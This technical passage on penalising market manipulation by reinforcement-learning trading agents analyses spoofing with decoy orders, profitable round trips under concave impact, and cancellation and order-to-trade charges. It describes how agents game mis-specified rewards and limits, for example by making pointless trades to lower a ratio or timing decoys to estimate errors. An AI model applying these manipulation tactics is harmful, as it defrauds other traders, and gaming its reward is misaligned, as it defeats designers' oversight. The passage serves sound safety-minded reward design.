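where $V_t$ is the fair value. In many simulators the designer sets that value and therefore knows it. $E_t$ is negative for the informed buyer even when the baseline is no orders, which is an improvement. But it would also excuse spoofing in any share that happened to be too cheap. If the share in the worked example were really worth 100.10, the five decoys would have brought the bid 5 cents closer to its value. The agent would escape the penalty by luck, although it had no idea what the share was worth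 and had misled the other traders in the same way.

The judge considered DRW's conduct as well as the price. He found that DRW honestly wanted to trade at the prices it bid, according to FinanceFeeds' *CFTC not to appeal NY Court ruling in market manipulation case*. There was no credible evidence that DRW had ever made a bid it thought nobody could accept, or that its bids had scared off other traders. The baseline that keeps only orders meant to trade fits this reasoning fairly well. It would keep DRW's bids in both versions of the market, so the measured distortion would be zero, but it would remove the agent's five decoys.

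*Wilson* is a weak basis for a general rule, though. It is one trial judge's decision, the CFTC did not appeal, and it applied the law from before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) calls it unclear how the reasoning would apply to the manipulation provision the Act added. Skadden also pointed out that the decision conflicts with several CFTC settlements, which treated trading as attempted manipulation if the trader meant to affect a settlement price, even when the trades also hedged a real risk.

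A penalty based only on distortion would miss more than failed attempts. Ledgerwood, Keyte and colleagues (2019), in *The Intersection of Market Manipulation Law and Monopolization Under the Sherman Act*, explain that the SEC can win a case under its fraud-based rule without proving any effect on the market.

### How economists define manipulation

Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991) that no satisfactory definition of manipulation existed and that the law should abandon the concept. They also doubted that anyone could profit from manipulation through trading alone. Buying raises the price, but the manipulator then has to sell, which lowers it. In the example from Fox and colleagues, the quotes rose by 10 cents for every 1,000 shares bought. If they had also fallen by 10 cents for every 1,000 sold, the trader would have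 bought and sold at the same average price of 10.55 dollars and lost money after fees.

So the profit depends on the market reacting more strongly in one direction than in the other. Fox and colleagues think this is fairly rare but does happen. One of their examples is a bond that converts into shares at the share price on the day of conversion. Suppose someone holds 250,000 dollars of these bonds while the share price is 10 dollars. The holder sells 50,000 borrowed shares, which drives the price down to 5 dollars, and receives an average of 7.50 dollars a share, or 375,000 dollars. At the new price the bonds convert into exactly 50,000 shares, which the holder uses to repay the loan. The holder makes a profit of 125,000 dollars without having to buy shares in the market, which would have pushed the price back up.

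The economist Adam Clark-Joseph found eight high-frequency traders in stock-index futures who regularly lost money on small orders but sometimes made a lot from series of large ones. He argues that the small orders tested how easily the price would move. A learning agent could discover the same thing by trial and error. Decoy orders make it easier still, because the agent can cancel them without trading. The price may fall when the agent cancels the five orders, but by then it has sold its shares.

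Fox and colleagues base their own definition of manipulation on the source of the profit. They set aside every other motive for trading, such as using information, supplying liquidity, saving, or adjusting risk, so any profit a trader still expects must come from the trader's own effect on the price. They would sanction only a trader who had good reason at the time to expect the market to respond unevenly. A trader who profits from an uneven response by accident is not a manipulator. This gives a designer a reason to base an agent's penalty on the artificial profit it could expect when it acted, rather than on what it actually made.

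The main objection to this definition is that it is hard to apply. Fox and colleagues, who agree that finding evidence of the motive is the critical problem, report that Fischel and Ross recognised a similar concept but thought nobody could apply it. The problem is smaller for a program that the designer can rerun under different conditions, but it remains because the list of legitimate motives has no obvious end. If the designer forgets one, the profit from it will look artificial.

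Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, define manipulation by its harm instead. As Fox and colleagues describe the proposal, a strategy counts as manipulative only if it makes prices less accurate and also makes the market less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price. Fox and colleagues object that a strategy that greatly harms either accuracy or liquidity but slightly improves the other would not count as manipulative.

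A simulator could easily make this mistake in the worked example. While the five decoys are in the book, anyone can sell the agent another 10,000 shares, so liquidity measured at that moment rises. The damage comes later, when market makers who have lost money to such schemes protect themselves with wider spreads and smaller orders. Fox and colleagues argue that this can matter more than the inaccurate price, which is often brief. The cost to other traders is therefore not proportional to the distortion in cents, and a designer who wants to penalize the harm would need a simulation long enough for market makers to adapt.

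Ledgerwood and Carpenter give a fourth definition in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2012). They define one common kind of manipulation as deliberately losing money on unusual trades that help set a price, in order to gain on other positions whose value depends on that price. They also quote a CFTC commissioner who said in 2010 that the agency had won only one manipulation prosecution in 35 years.

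Ledgerwood and Carpenter's framework has three parts. The trigger is the conduct that moves the price, the target is the position that benefits, and the nexus is the price that connects them. They measure the loss on the trigger against the best alternative the trader had, so a trade can show an accounting profit and still be uneconomic. This measure suits cases where a trader overpays near the close to raise the value of a derivative, but it is less suited to the five decoys, which cost almost nothing unless they fill by accident. They also extend the framework to outright fraud, which they treat as costless to the manipulator, so a loss can no longer serve as the warning sign in those cases.

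They acknowledge that traders lose money for many lawful reasons, such as stupidity or an urgent need for cash, so they require the losses to be anomalous as well as deliberate. A human trader can nearly always explain afterwards why a bad trade looked sensible at the time. With a learning agent, the designer could train a second copy whose reward leaves out the target position and see whether it still makes the trade. If it doesn't, the target position was probably the reason for the trade. The designer should run this test only after training, since an agent that is still learning makes many losing trades as it explores.

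### Removing the artificial part of the profit

The 40-dollar profit in the worked example consists of a loss of 10 dollars at the undistorted bid and a gain of 50 from the higher price. In general, let trade $k$ be for $q_k$ shares at price $P_k$, let $s_k$ be $+1$ for a sale and $-1$ for a purchase, and let $P_k^b$ be the baseline price at that moment. If the agent ends with no shares, its profit is

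$$\sum_k s_k q_k P_k \;=\; \sum_k s_k q_k P_k^b \;+\; A, \qquad A = \sum_k s_k q_k \left(P_k - P_k^b\right).$$

$A$ is the artificial part. It is 50 dollars in the worked example, since the decoys affected only the price of the sale.

With the no-orders baseline, this measure penalizes informed trading less than the distortion does. The informed buyer paid an average of 10.55 dollars for shares that would have cost her 10.10 if her own buying had not raised the price, so her purchases contribute −4,500 dollars to $A$. If she sells after the company has published good results, the sale adds nothing, because the price would have risen without her. Her $A$ is then negative, which means she has made no artificial profit. The uninformed buyer's $A$ is about +3,000 dollars. However, if the informed buyer sells before the results come out, at a price that only her own buying has raised, the formula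 will treat her much as it treats him.

A negative $A$ creates a problem of its own. If the reward simply subtracted $A$, the informed buyer would get back the 4,500 dollars that her own purchases cost her, and an agent trained on that reward would stop caring how much its trades moved the price. The designer should therefore subtract the artificial part only when it is positive:

$$r' = r - \max(0, \hat{A}),$$

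where $r$ is the profit for the episode and $\hat{A}$ is the designer's estimate of $A$.

With a correct estimate, the agent's reward for spoofing falls from 40 dollars to −10, the same as for selling at once. Its choice then depends on accidental fills and fees, as in the removal test. The agent sells honestly if they cost it 2 dollars on average, but keeps posting the decoys if they earn it 3. The subtraction removes the profit from the higher price but does not penalize the agent for misleading other traders.

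### What happens when the estimate is wrong

In the version where the decoys cost 2 dollars, the designer could compare the agent's market with the same market with only the decoys removed. If the agent sells at once, it has no decoys to remove, so it incurs no charge and its result is −10. If it posts decoys, the charge depends on the designer's estimate of the baseline bid, whose true value is 99.99. If it stays out of the market, its result is zero.

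| Estimated baseline bid | Charge for spoofing | Reward for spoofing | If it already holds the shares | If it holds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.97 | 70 | −32 | Sells at once | Stays out |
| 99.98 | 60 | −22 | Sells at once | Stays out |
| 99.99 (correct) | 50 | −12 | Sells at once | Stays out |
| 100.00 | 40 | −2 | Spoofs | Stays out |
| 100.01 | 30 | +8 | Spoofs | Buys shares in order to spoof |

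If the estimate is one cent too high, the agent learns to spoof whenever it has shares to sell. At two cents too high, it learns to buy shares so that it can spoof while selling them. These errors are one or two hundredths of a per cent of a price of about 100 dollars, and the estimate has to be that accurate for a hypothetical market.

Setting the estimate too low penalizes lawful traders, although it looks like the safer error in the table. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at 99.99 and sells them at 100.00, earning its usual 10 dollars. If the designer's model wrongly puts the baseline price for the sale at 99.99, the charge removes the whole 10 dollars. If the error is two cents, the market maker loses 10 dollars in reward on every round trip, and an agent trained this way would learn to stop quoting.

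A badly chosen baseline can do as much damage as a badly estimated price. Suppose the designer's honest reference policy would have kept one genuine buy order in the book, and that order would have raised the best bid to 100.01. The charge then falls to 30 dollars, which is less than the 38 dollars the agent gains by spoofing, so the agent learns to spoof even though the simulator is accurate. Building the reference policy from records of the agent's own past behaviour would be worse. If those records include the decoys, the baseline bid is 100.04, the charge is zero, and the agent keeps the full 38 dollars.

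Random errors don't cancel out either. Suppose the true distortion is zero and the estimated baseline price is equally likely to be two cents too high or two cents too low. When the estimate is too low, an agent selling 1,000 shares is charged 20 dollars. When it is too high, the agent gets nothing back, because the formula subtracts only positive amounts. The average charge is therefore 10 dollars, again equal to everything the market maker earned, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

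Some errors also follow a pattern that the agent can see. The estimated baseline might be right on average but two cents too high whenever few shares are on offer near the best price. An agent that observes the book would learn to post decoys at those times, when spoofing is worth 8 dollars, and to sell without decoys the rest of the time. The average error would still look small, so the designer would have to check the estimate separately in the situations where the trained agent posts orders that it doesn't want filled.

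## Penalising price impact

A designer who can't estimate a baseline price accurately enough could instead penalise price impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders or trades cause, which is easier to measure. Brokers already track it because it makes large orders more expensive for their clients, and researchers who train agents to carry out such orders often build this cost into the reward. Manipulators have to move prices too, but they move them in their own favour, and a penalty based on the usual cost measures would count that as a saving.

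### The Almgren-Chriss cost

The standard model comes from Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*. A trader has $X$ shares to sell over several steps and sells $q_k$ of them in step $k$. Permanent impact lowers the market price for the rest of the sale. Temporary impact lowers only the price received in that step, because the trader uses up the best bids and new ones arrive afterwards. In the simplest version, with steps of length one,

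$$S_k = S_{k-1} - \theta q_k + \sigma \xi_k, \qquad \tilde S_k = S_{k-1} - \varepsilon - \kappa q_k.$$

Here $S_k$ is the market price after step $k$, $\tilde S_k$ is the price the trader receives, and $\sigma \xi_k$ is a random movement. The constant $\varepsilon$ covers half the bid-ask spread plus fees, while $\theta$ sets the size of the permanent impact and $\kappa$ sets the size of the temporary impact.

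The cost of the sale is its implementation shortfall, which is the value of the shares at the starting price minus the money received, $X S_0 - \sum_k q_k \tilde S_k$. If the trader only sells, its expected value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\theta X^2 + \varepsilon X + \left(\kappa - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta\right)\sum_k q_k^2.$$

The sum of squares makes large, fast trades expensive. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is half a cent, and every 1,000 shares sold lower the market price by 0.2 cents and the price received in that step by 1 cent. Selling 10,000 shares at once then costs 1,050 dollars on average, while selling them in ten equal pieces costs 240. Slower selling leaves the trader exposed to random price movements for longer, so Almgren and Chriss minimise the expected shortfall plus a multiple of its variance.

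Researchers in reinforcement learning adopted this measure early. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025), the first agent for this task used Q-learning on historical trades to minimise its shortfall. In *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss framework for optimal trade execution* (2014), Hendricks and Wilcox let an agent adjust an Almgren-Chriss schedule as spreads and volumes changed. The agent reduced the shortfall by up to 10.3 per cent on average in a sample of South African shares. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards the agent with its profit or loss in each period, using Almgren-Chriss prices.

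Some designers add an explicit impact penalty. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a buying agent the reward

$$r_t = q_t\,(P_0 - P_t) - a\,d_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the number of shares bought, $P_t$ their average price and $P_0$ the price when the agent started. The penalty is proportional to $d_t$, the depth of the order book that the agent's market order consumes. At the end, the agent also pays for any shares it has failed to buy.

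If a simulator's prices react to the agent's trades, the agent's cash already reflects the cost of impact, so a penalty on impact makes the agent weigh that cost more heavily than an ordinary profit-maximiser would. If the simulator replays recorded prices, the designer has to calculate the impact from a formula, or the agent will learn that large orders cost no more per share than small ones.

Neither version discourages the decoys in the worked example. When the agent starts to sell its 1,000 shares, the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask is 99.995. Selling at 99.99 produces a shortfall of 5 dollars. Selling at 100.04 after posting the five decoys produces a shortfall of −45 dollars, which counts as excellent execution. The decoys therefore lower the shortfall by 50 dollars, the same amount they add to the agent's profit. The penalty on depth does not reduce this gain either,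 because the decoys never trade and the final sale is for 1,000 shares with or without them.

Hard limits on the execution price don't solve this. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) argues that agents for this task need hard controls on completion, credit and price as well as a good average shortfall. A rule against selling more than two cents below the starting price would protect the client from a bad sale, but it would allow the manipulated sale, which is 4.5 cents above the starting price.

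The shortfall also leaves out other people's losses. In the worked example, it doesn't include the loss to the buyer at 100.04. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) trains two agents to sell in the same simulated market. Each agent's sales lower the market price for the other, but each agent's shortfall covers only its own shares.

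### Making money from one's own impact

An agent may also be able to profit from its impact without posting any decoys. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, study when this is possible. They consider round trips, in which purchases and sales add up to zero. A round trip is a price manipulation in their sense if its expected profit is positive. Tsaknaki and colleagues call the opportunity a dynamic arbitrage. If $v_t$ is the volume bought at step $t$, negative for a sale, and $C_T$ is the cash left at the end, the conditions are

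$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[C_T] > 0.$$

Huberman and Stanzl define manipulation by expected profit, without reference to intent or deception, so their definition does not settle whether the trading is illegal. It also does not cover decoy orders, because their model allows only market orders.

They prove that if permanent impact stays the same over time, it must be linear to rule out such round trips. With linear impact, selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by exactly as much as buying them raised it. Temporary impact does not have to be linear. The Almgren-Chriss model above has linear permanent impact, and its best strategy for selling a block of shares never includes a purchase.

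Real price impact looks concave rather than linear, though, meaning that doubling the size of a trade usually less than doubles the price change. According to *FlowOE* (2025), one way to reconcile this with the theory is to keep permanent impact linear and assume that the curvature comes from temporary impact, or from transient impact, which fades gradually.

Transient impact can create the same problem. Curato, Gatheral and Lillo (2014), in *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact*, looked for the cheapest way to buy a fixed number of shares in a market with concave transient impact. The best schedule alternated short bursts of buying with long periods of slow selling, which pushed the price down before the next burst. In some cases the expected cost was negative, so the trader would have profited on average. *Calibration of optimal execution of financial transactions* (2012)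 found a similar alternation for four stocks when it ignored the bid-ask spread, although the total cost stayed positive. An agent whose only task is to buy could therefore learn to sell some shares along the way.

Curato and colleagues conclude that their basic model must be misspecified, because it allows traders to make money from nothing. Real markets may therefore not offer such profits. But an agent trained in a simulator built on that model will still learn to exploit the flaw, and may try the same trades on a real exchange. In a simulator with perfectly linear impact, by contrast, the agent can't learn how to act in a market that reacts unevenly.

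### Can a learner find the profitable round trip?

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested this in a market with concave permanent impact. A trade of $v$ moves the market price by $\theta\,|v|^{\delta}$, up for a purchase and down for a sale. Temporary impact is linear, so it costs $\kappa v^2$. They set $\theta = 0.0001$, $\kappa = 0.0003$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and gave the trader $T = 21$ steps. Because $\delta$ is so low, a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. A trader can therefore raise the price with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large trades that lower it much less.

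They first work out the best strategy with just two speeds. The trader buys $v$ in each of the first $n$ steps and sells the whole position at a constant rate in the remaining $u = T-n$. The expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_T] = G\,v^{1+\delta} - K v^2,$$

with

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta n\,\Big(n + 1 - (u-1)\,(n/u)^{\delta}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad K = \frac{\kappa\, n\, T}{u}.$$

When $G$ is positive, the gain is largest at the speed

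$$v^* = \left(\frac{(1+\delta)\,G}{2K}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}.$$

For 17 steps of buying and 4 of selling, $G$ is about 0.01235 and $K$ about 0.02678. The best buying speed is 0.218 and the expected gain is 0.00104, in the model's units. The 17 purchases raise the price by about 0.00146, and the 4 sales lower it by only 0.00040. (Buying for 18 steps at a speed of 0.184 is better by a hair.)

The agent was not given any of these formulas. It learned through deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two neural networks. The actor chooses how much to buy or sell, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training adjusts the actor towards trades that the critic estimates will earn more reward. The agent observed only its inventory, the time step and the market price. Random noise in its trades made it try different amounts, and this noise faded during training. After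 500 simulated episodes, the agent had settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last one.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a trader that was given the correct equations but had to estimate $\theta$, $\kappa$ and $\delta$ from simulated orders executed at a constant speed. This trader then used a numerical optimiser to find the most profitable round trip for those estimates. They gave it either 500 or 5,000 orders, and repeated the procedure 100 times because the results varied so much. They tested each strategy on 1,000 new simulations. The table gives average gains in ten-thousandths for three levels of volatility $\sigma$, the size of the random price movements.

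| Trader | Low (0.002) | Intermediate (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, true parameters | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Numerical optimiser, true parameters | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Estimated parameters, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Estimated parameters, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| DDPG learner, 500 episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At low volatility, the learner made a statistically significant profit, but the model-based trader with 5,000 orders made more than twice as much. With only 500 orders, the model-based trader lost heavily. At intermediate volatility, the learner did better than both model-based traders. Tsaknaki and colleagues count the 5,000-order trader as profitable here too, but its result differed significantly from zero in only 5 of the 100 repetitions, about as many as chance alone would produce. Even the strategies that used the true parameters did not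 make profits that were significant at the usual 5 per cent level at this volatility.

The model-based trader did badly because its estimates were poor. The true exponent was 0.1, but at intermediate volatility the trader's average estimate was 0.79 from 500 orders and 0.48 from 5,000. It probably lost so much because underestimating the temporary cost makes very large trades look cheap. The learner did not need these estimates. Under the two-speed formula, the best strategy that buys for 20 steps and sells in one earns about 0.0005, the same as the learner's average at low and intermediate volatility.

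At high volatility, neither the learner nor the strategies with true parameters made a significant profit. The opportunity still existed, because the expected gain does not depend on volatility. But the result of a single two-speed round trip had a standard deviation of about 0.144, well over 100 times the expected gain, so 1,000 tests were too few to detect that gain.

It is hard to say which volatility level is realistic. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived the high value from Microsoft shares in April 2018, as the volatility over a whole order lasting 0.39 of a day, but their model applies it to each of the 21 steps. Spread across the steps, it would be about 0.0037 per step, not far above the intermediate level.

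The reward also makes the discovery less impressive. At each step, the agent received $S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$. This adds the value of the shares it bought, whereas a cash flow would subtract it. Tsaknaki and colleagues attribute the agent's preference for buying first to this sign. When they reversed it, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. Either order can be profitable in the model because purchases and sales have symmetrical effects. But each reward favours trading in one direction at every step, and the rules require the agent to close its position at the end, so part of the strategy may have come from the experiment's design.

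### Raising the cost of large trades

A designer could respond by subtracting a penalty of $\lambda v_t^2$ at every step, which increases the quadratic cost by replacing $\kappa$ with $\kappa + \lambda$ in the formula for $K$. With 17 steps of buying, the agent's best response is as follows, with gains again in ten-thousandths.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Best buying speed | Cash gain | Reward after penalty |
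|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.218 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.0003 | 0.101 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.0027 | 0.017 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.0297 | 0.0013 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

However heavy the penalty, manipulation remains profitable at a low enough trading speed. The profit grows with the speed to the power 1.1, and the penalty grows with its square. Halving the speed therefore cuts the profit by slightly more than half but the penalty by three quarters. On a real exchange, a minimum order size or a fixed fee would eventually make slower manipulation unprofitable.

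An honest agent with a fixed quantity to buy can't reduce its penalty by trading less, as the manipulator does. The unpenalised manipulator builds up a position of about 3.7 units. If an honest agent has to buy that amount over the 21 steps, its penalty at a weight of 0.0027 is at least 0.0018. The manipulator's penalty at that weight is only about 0.00007 because it has shrunk its trades.

Curato and colleagues eliminated negative costs with an impact term that rises faster than trade size, once its weight was large enough. The expected cost was still −0.00245 at a weight of 0.1, but +0.0167 at 0.5. This is consistent with the table, because their trader had to buy a fixed number of shares and could not scale down the whole scheme.

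A charge proportional to volume works differently. Let the agent pay $c$ for every unit it buys or sells. With 17 steps of buying it trades $34v$ units in total, so its reward is

$$0.01235\,v^{1.1} - 0.02678\,v^2 - 34\,c\,v.$$

For very small trades, the charge is now larger than the profit, because $v$ shrinks more slowly than $v^{1.1}$. The round trip is unprofitable at every speed if $c$ is above about 0.00023. This threshold changes with how the 21 steps are divided between buying and selling, and is highest, at about 0.0003, for 20 steps of buying and one of selling. A strategy with more than two speeds might still be profitable at that charge.

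The threshold exists only because the quadratic cost limits trade size. Without that cost, a charge of 0.0003 would stop small round trips, but any buying speed above about 0.15 would be profitable in the 17-step version. A designer therefore needs the quadratic cost to deter large trades and the proportional charge to deter small ones.

Curato and colleagues also tried a proportional charge in the form of a spread cost. When they set it at 10 per cent of the impact cost of a steady purchase, the expected cost of the order rose from below zero to 0.0059. At 50 per cent, it was 0.026. Even at the higher charge, the cheapest schedule included some selling, which disappeared only when they forbade it. That hard constraint suits an agent with a single order to buy, but a market maker couldn't operate under it.

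Honest traders also pay a proportional charge on every share. The spoofing scheme in the worked example earns 40 dollars on 2,000 shares traded, so a charge of more than 2 cents a share would stop the agent from buying shares to spoof. The market maker also trades 2,000 shares in a round trip but earns only 10 dollars, so it would lose money if the charge were above half a cent a share.

Once the agent holds the shares, the charge doesn't affect whether it spoofs. It pays the same amount on the 1,000 shares it sells whether or not it posts decoy orders first, so spoofing still earns it 50 dollars more, whatever the rate of the charge.

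### Where an impact charge helps

An impact charge is most useful against manipulation that requires large, fast trades. In the earlier example, selling 10,000 shares at once costs 810 dollars more than selling them in ten pieces. A penalty equal to the shortfall would double that difference to 1,620 dollars, so an agent that wanted to push the price down just before the close would prefer a single large sale only if it expected to gain more than that. If it holds options that would gain 5,000 dollars, it will still make the sale, and the designer could not tell why from an impact term on the shares alone.

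The charge is also zero whenever the agent moves the price without trading. An agent could publish a false rumour, wait for other people to buy, and then sell its shares slowly enough to incur almost no impact cost. The five decoys also incur no charge, because both the quadratic and the proportional charge apply only to executed volume. To penalise them, the designer has to charge for orders that the agent posts and then cancels.

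## Charging for cancelled orders and messages

The designer can charge the agent for each order it cancels, for each share in those orders, or for both:

$$r' = r - c\,n - k\,v,$$

where $n$ is the number of cancelled orders and $v$ the number of cancelled shares. There are also two common hard constraints. A minimum resting time forbids the agent to cancel an order until it has been in the book for, say, one second. A cap on the order-to-trade ratio limits how many orders and order changes the agent may send for each trade it makes. (Byrd went further and trained an agent that could not cancel at all.)

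All of these measures also affect honest market makers, which constantly replace their orders. The learning market maker in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) constantly replaces its orders even though each new one joins the back of the queue.

### A charge per order or per share

In the worked example, the agent makes 40 dollars and cancels five orders, so a charge of 8 dollars per cancelled order removes the profit. If the agent already holds the 1,000 shares, it gains 50 dollars from the decoys, so the charge has to be above 10 dollars. But the agent could post one decoy of 10,000 shares instead of five decoys of 2,000. If other traders react the same way, it pays the 8-dollar charge once and keeps 32 dollars of the original 40-dollar profit.

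A market maker might post 100 orders of 1,000 shares each and cancel 95 of them. If it earns 5 dollars on each of the other five, half of the 10 dollars it usually makes on a round trip, it earns 25 dollars in total and pays 760 dollars in charges.

A charge of 0.4 cents per cancelled share also costs the agent 40 dollars, and merging the decoys no longer reduces that cost. The market maker's bill falls by half but is still about 15 times what the market maker earned.

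| Charge in dollars | 8 dollars per cancelled order | 0.4 cents per cancelled share |
|---|---|---|
| Five decoys of 2,000 shares | 40 | 40 |
| One decoy of 10,000 shares | 8 | 40 |
| Market maker that earned 25 dollars | 760 | 380 |

A lower rate doesn't solve the problem. If the market maker earns $e$ on each share that trades, and a fraction $f$ of its posted shares trade, it makes money only if

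$$k < e\,\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

With $e$ at half a cent and $f$ at 5 per cent, the limit is about 0.026 cents per share. The decoys would then cost the agent less than 3 dollars. To stop an agent that already holds the shares, $k$ must exceed half a cent, and the market maker can afford that only if more than half of its posted shares trade.

Few market makers that update their orders quickly will reach that level. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, estimated fill rates by adding imaginary orders to the back of the queue at the best price in Nasdaq records. In a balanced book for Apple shares, about 6 per cent of sell orders and 7 per cent of buy orders traded within half a second, and about half traded within five seconds. A market maker facing a per-share charge would therefore learn to leave its orders in the book for longer, or to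 stop quoting.

The agent can also adapt by selling more shares with the same decoys. The decoys add 5 cents to the price of every share it sells, while the charge depends only on how many decoy shares it cancels. If it could sell 3,000 shares at 100.04, it would gain 150 dollars from the decoys and pay only 50 dollars in charges, at half a cent per cancelled share.

A designer who charges the agent a deposit for every share it posts should return the deposit only for shares that trade. If the agent got it back whenever an order left the book, the deposits and refunds would cancel out, and the agent would have no less reason to spoof. The designer would have accidentally created a form of potential-based reward shaping, which adds changes in some function of the state to the reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and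 Weiss, 2026) uses this kind of shaping to speed up training.

### The order-to-trade ratio

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2016) sets out how exchanges calculate this ratio for each member and each instrument:

$$\frac{\text{total orders}}{\text{total transactions}} - 1.$$

Exchanges calculate the ratio of orders to transactions twice, once by number and once by volume, and exceeding either maximum is a breach. A cancellation counts as an order. Changing an order counts as two, because it combines a cancellation and a new order, and changing a two-sided quote counts as four. A market maker that updates both of its prices every second would therefore be counted as sending 14,400 orders an hour.

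In the worked example, the agent sends seven orders and five cancellations and makes two trades, so its ratio is 12/2 − 1 = 5 by message count and 22,000/2,000 − 1 = 10 by volume. The market maker above sends 100 orders and 95 cancellations for five trades, so its ratio is 38 on both measures. Each exchange sets its own maximum under the regulation, but any maximum that lets this market maker operate would also permit the five decoys. With a maximum of 38, the agent could post 38,000 shares of decoys for its two trades.

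The agent can also lower its ratio by trading more. If it makes another 100 trades of 100 shares each with market orders, its ratio falls from 5 to about 0.1 by number and from 10 to about 1.7 by volume. The calculation normally covers a whole trading session, so the extra trades can come hours before or after the decoys. Using the ratio as a constraint in training would give the agent a reason to make pointless trades.

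Some decoys need no cancellation message. García Arenas points out that a trader on Nasdaq can give an order an expiry time, after which it disappears by itself. Five expiring decoys would reduce the agent's ratio by number from 5 to 2.5, and a charge on cancellation messages would not apply to them. The charge should therefore cover every share that leaves the book without trading.

The ratio can still serve its original purpose. The European Commission introduced the calculation to prevent disorderly trading and excessive volatility, which very large numbers of messages can cause even when nobody is spoofing.

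### A minimum resting time

A minimum resting time makes decoys riskier because other traders have longer to trade against them. In García Arenas's estimates for Apple, a buy order at the best bid of a buy-heavy book had a 5 per cent chance of trading within half a second, 12 per cent within one second and 47 per cent within five. For Cisco, the chance within five seconds was only 7 per cent. A rule that deters spoofing in one share may therefore do little to deter it in another. Decoys placed behind the best bid, as in the worked example, are even less likely to trade.

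A one-second minimum before an order can be cancelled would have forbidden the 0.6-second episode that Wang and colleagues reproduce. It would also stop a market maker from withdrawing a bid when bad news arrives. If the market falls by two cents during that second and someone sells the market maker 1,000 shares at the old price, the market maker loses 20 dollars, as much as it earns on four ordinary trades. It would probably respond by offering to trade fewer shares or widening its spread.

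### When a learning market maker spoofs

To set the charges above, the designer must already know what the decoys gain. The model by Cartea and colleagues can help work this out, and its latest version is in García Arenas's thesis.

At each step, the market maker observes its inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, balanced or sell-heavy. It can post a small or a large limit order on either side, buy or sell one unit with a market order, or do nothing. Its limit orders disappear before the next step if they have not traded, and at most one unit of a large order can trade. A large buy order usually makes the book buy-heavy at the next step, because other traders need time to notice it and react. The reward is

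$$u = Y - \alpha q^2,$$

where $Y$ is the change in wealth, $q$ is the inventory after the action and $\alpha$ is the market maker's aversion to inventory. A limit order earns half the spread on average if it trades, and a market order costs half the spread. The reward contains no charge for cancelling.

The decoys help the market maker to trade sooner but, unlike in the worked example, have no effect on the price. A penalty on price distortion would therefore be zero, even though a decoy might double the chance of a sale. In Apple shares, a sell order at the best ask had a 4.5 per cent chance of trading within half a second when the book was sell-heavy and a 9.3 per cent chance when it was buy-heavy.

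Suppose the market maker wants to sell shares it holds. If $\alpha$ is very high, it sells immediately with a market order. As $\alpha$ falls, its best action changes to a small sell order, then a large sell order, then a large buy order, and finally a small buy order, although some of these stages may be missing. It manipulates the market when it posts a large buy order and then posts a sell order once the book is buy-heavy.

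The market maker can have two motives for placing the large buy order. If it wants to get rid of its inventory, it hopes the order will not trade. If it wants to complete a round trip, buying one more unit at the bid and then selling quickly at the ask, it hopes the order will trade. García Arenas separates the motives by comparing the market maker's expected reward if the order trades with its expected reward if it does not. Within the range of $\alpha$ that produces manipulation, the market maker prefers a trade when $\alpha$ is low and no trade when it is high. García Arenas calls the order spoofing only when the market maker prefers no trade.

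García Arenas argues that the round trip is not ordinary market making, because only one unit can trade whatever the order's size. A small order would therefore bring the same immediate reward, so the only reason to post a large one is to tilt the book. This argument works in the model, but on a real exchange a market maker might post a large order because it is willing to trade all of it.

### The conditions for learning to spoof

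The model leads to conditions that a designer can check with order book data before training an agent. Let $p^a$ and $p^b$ be the chances that a sell order at the best ask and a buy order at the best bid trade within one step, with BH for a buy-heavy book and SH for a sell-heavy one. Sell orders must trade most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and buy orders the other way round. In addition,

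$$p^b_{BH} < p^a_{BH} \quad\text{and}\quad p^a_{SH} < p^b_{SH}.$$

For Apple at half-second steps, these are 5.2 versus 9.3 per cent and 4.5 versus 11.2 per cent. The third condition is that a large order makes the book tilt more often than it would by itself. The fourth is that $p^a_{BH}$ and $p^b_{SH}$ are fairly close. If all four conditions hold, some values of $\alpha$ make manipulation part of the best policy.

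García Arenas tested six Nasdaq stocks at time steps of half a second, one second and five seconds. The two inequalities held in all 18 cases, and the fourth condition failed only for Microsoft at half a second. The third condition is harder to test because it depends on how often a large decoy order fails to tilt the book. For most of the stocks, it would hold up to a failure rate of between 20 and 50 per cent. For Cisco and Intel, the limit was between 4 and 20 per cent, so decoys would have to work more reliably. An agent might still manipulate the market where a condition fails, because the conditions are sufficient for manipulation but not necessary. García Arenas also found manipulation in simulations with a closing time, a price trend, several price levels, or decoys that could trade two units.

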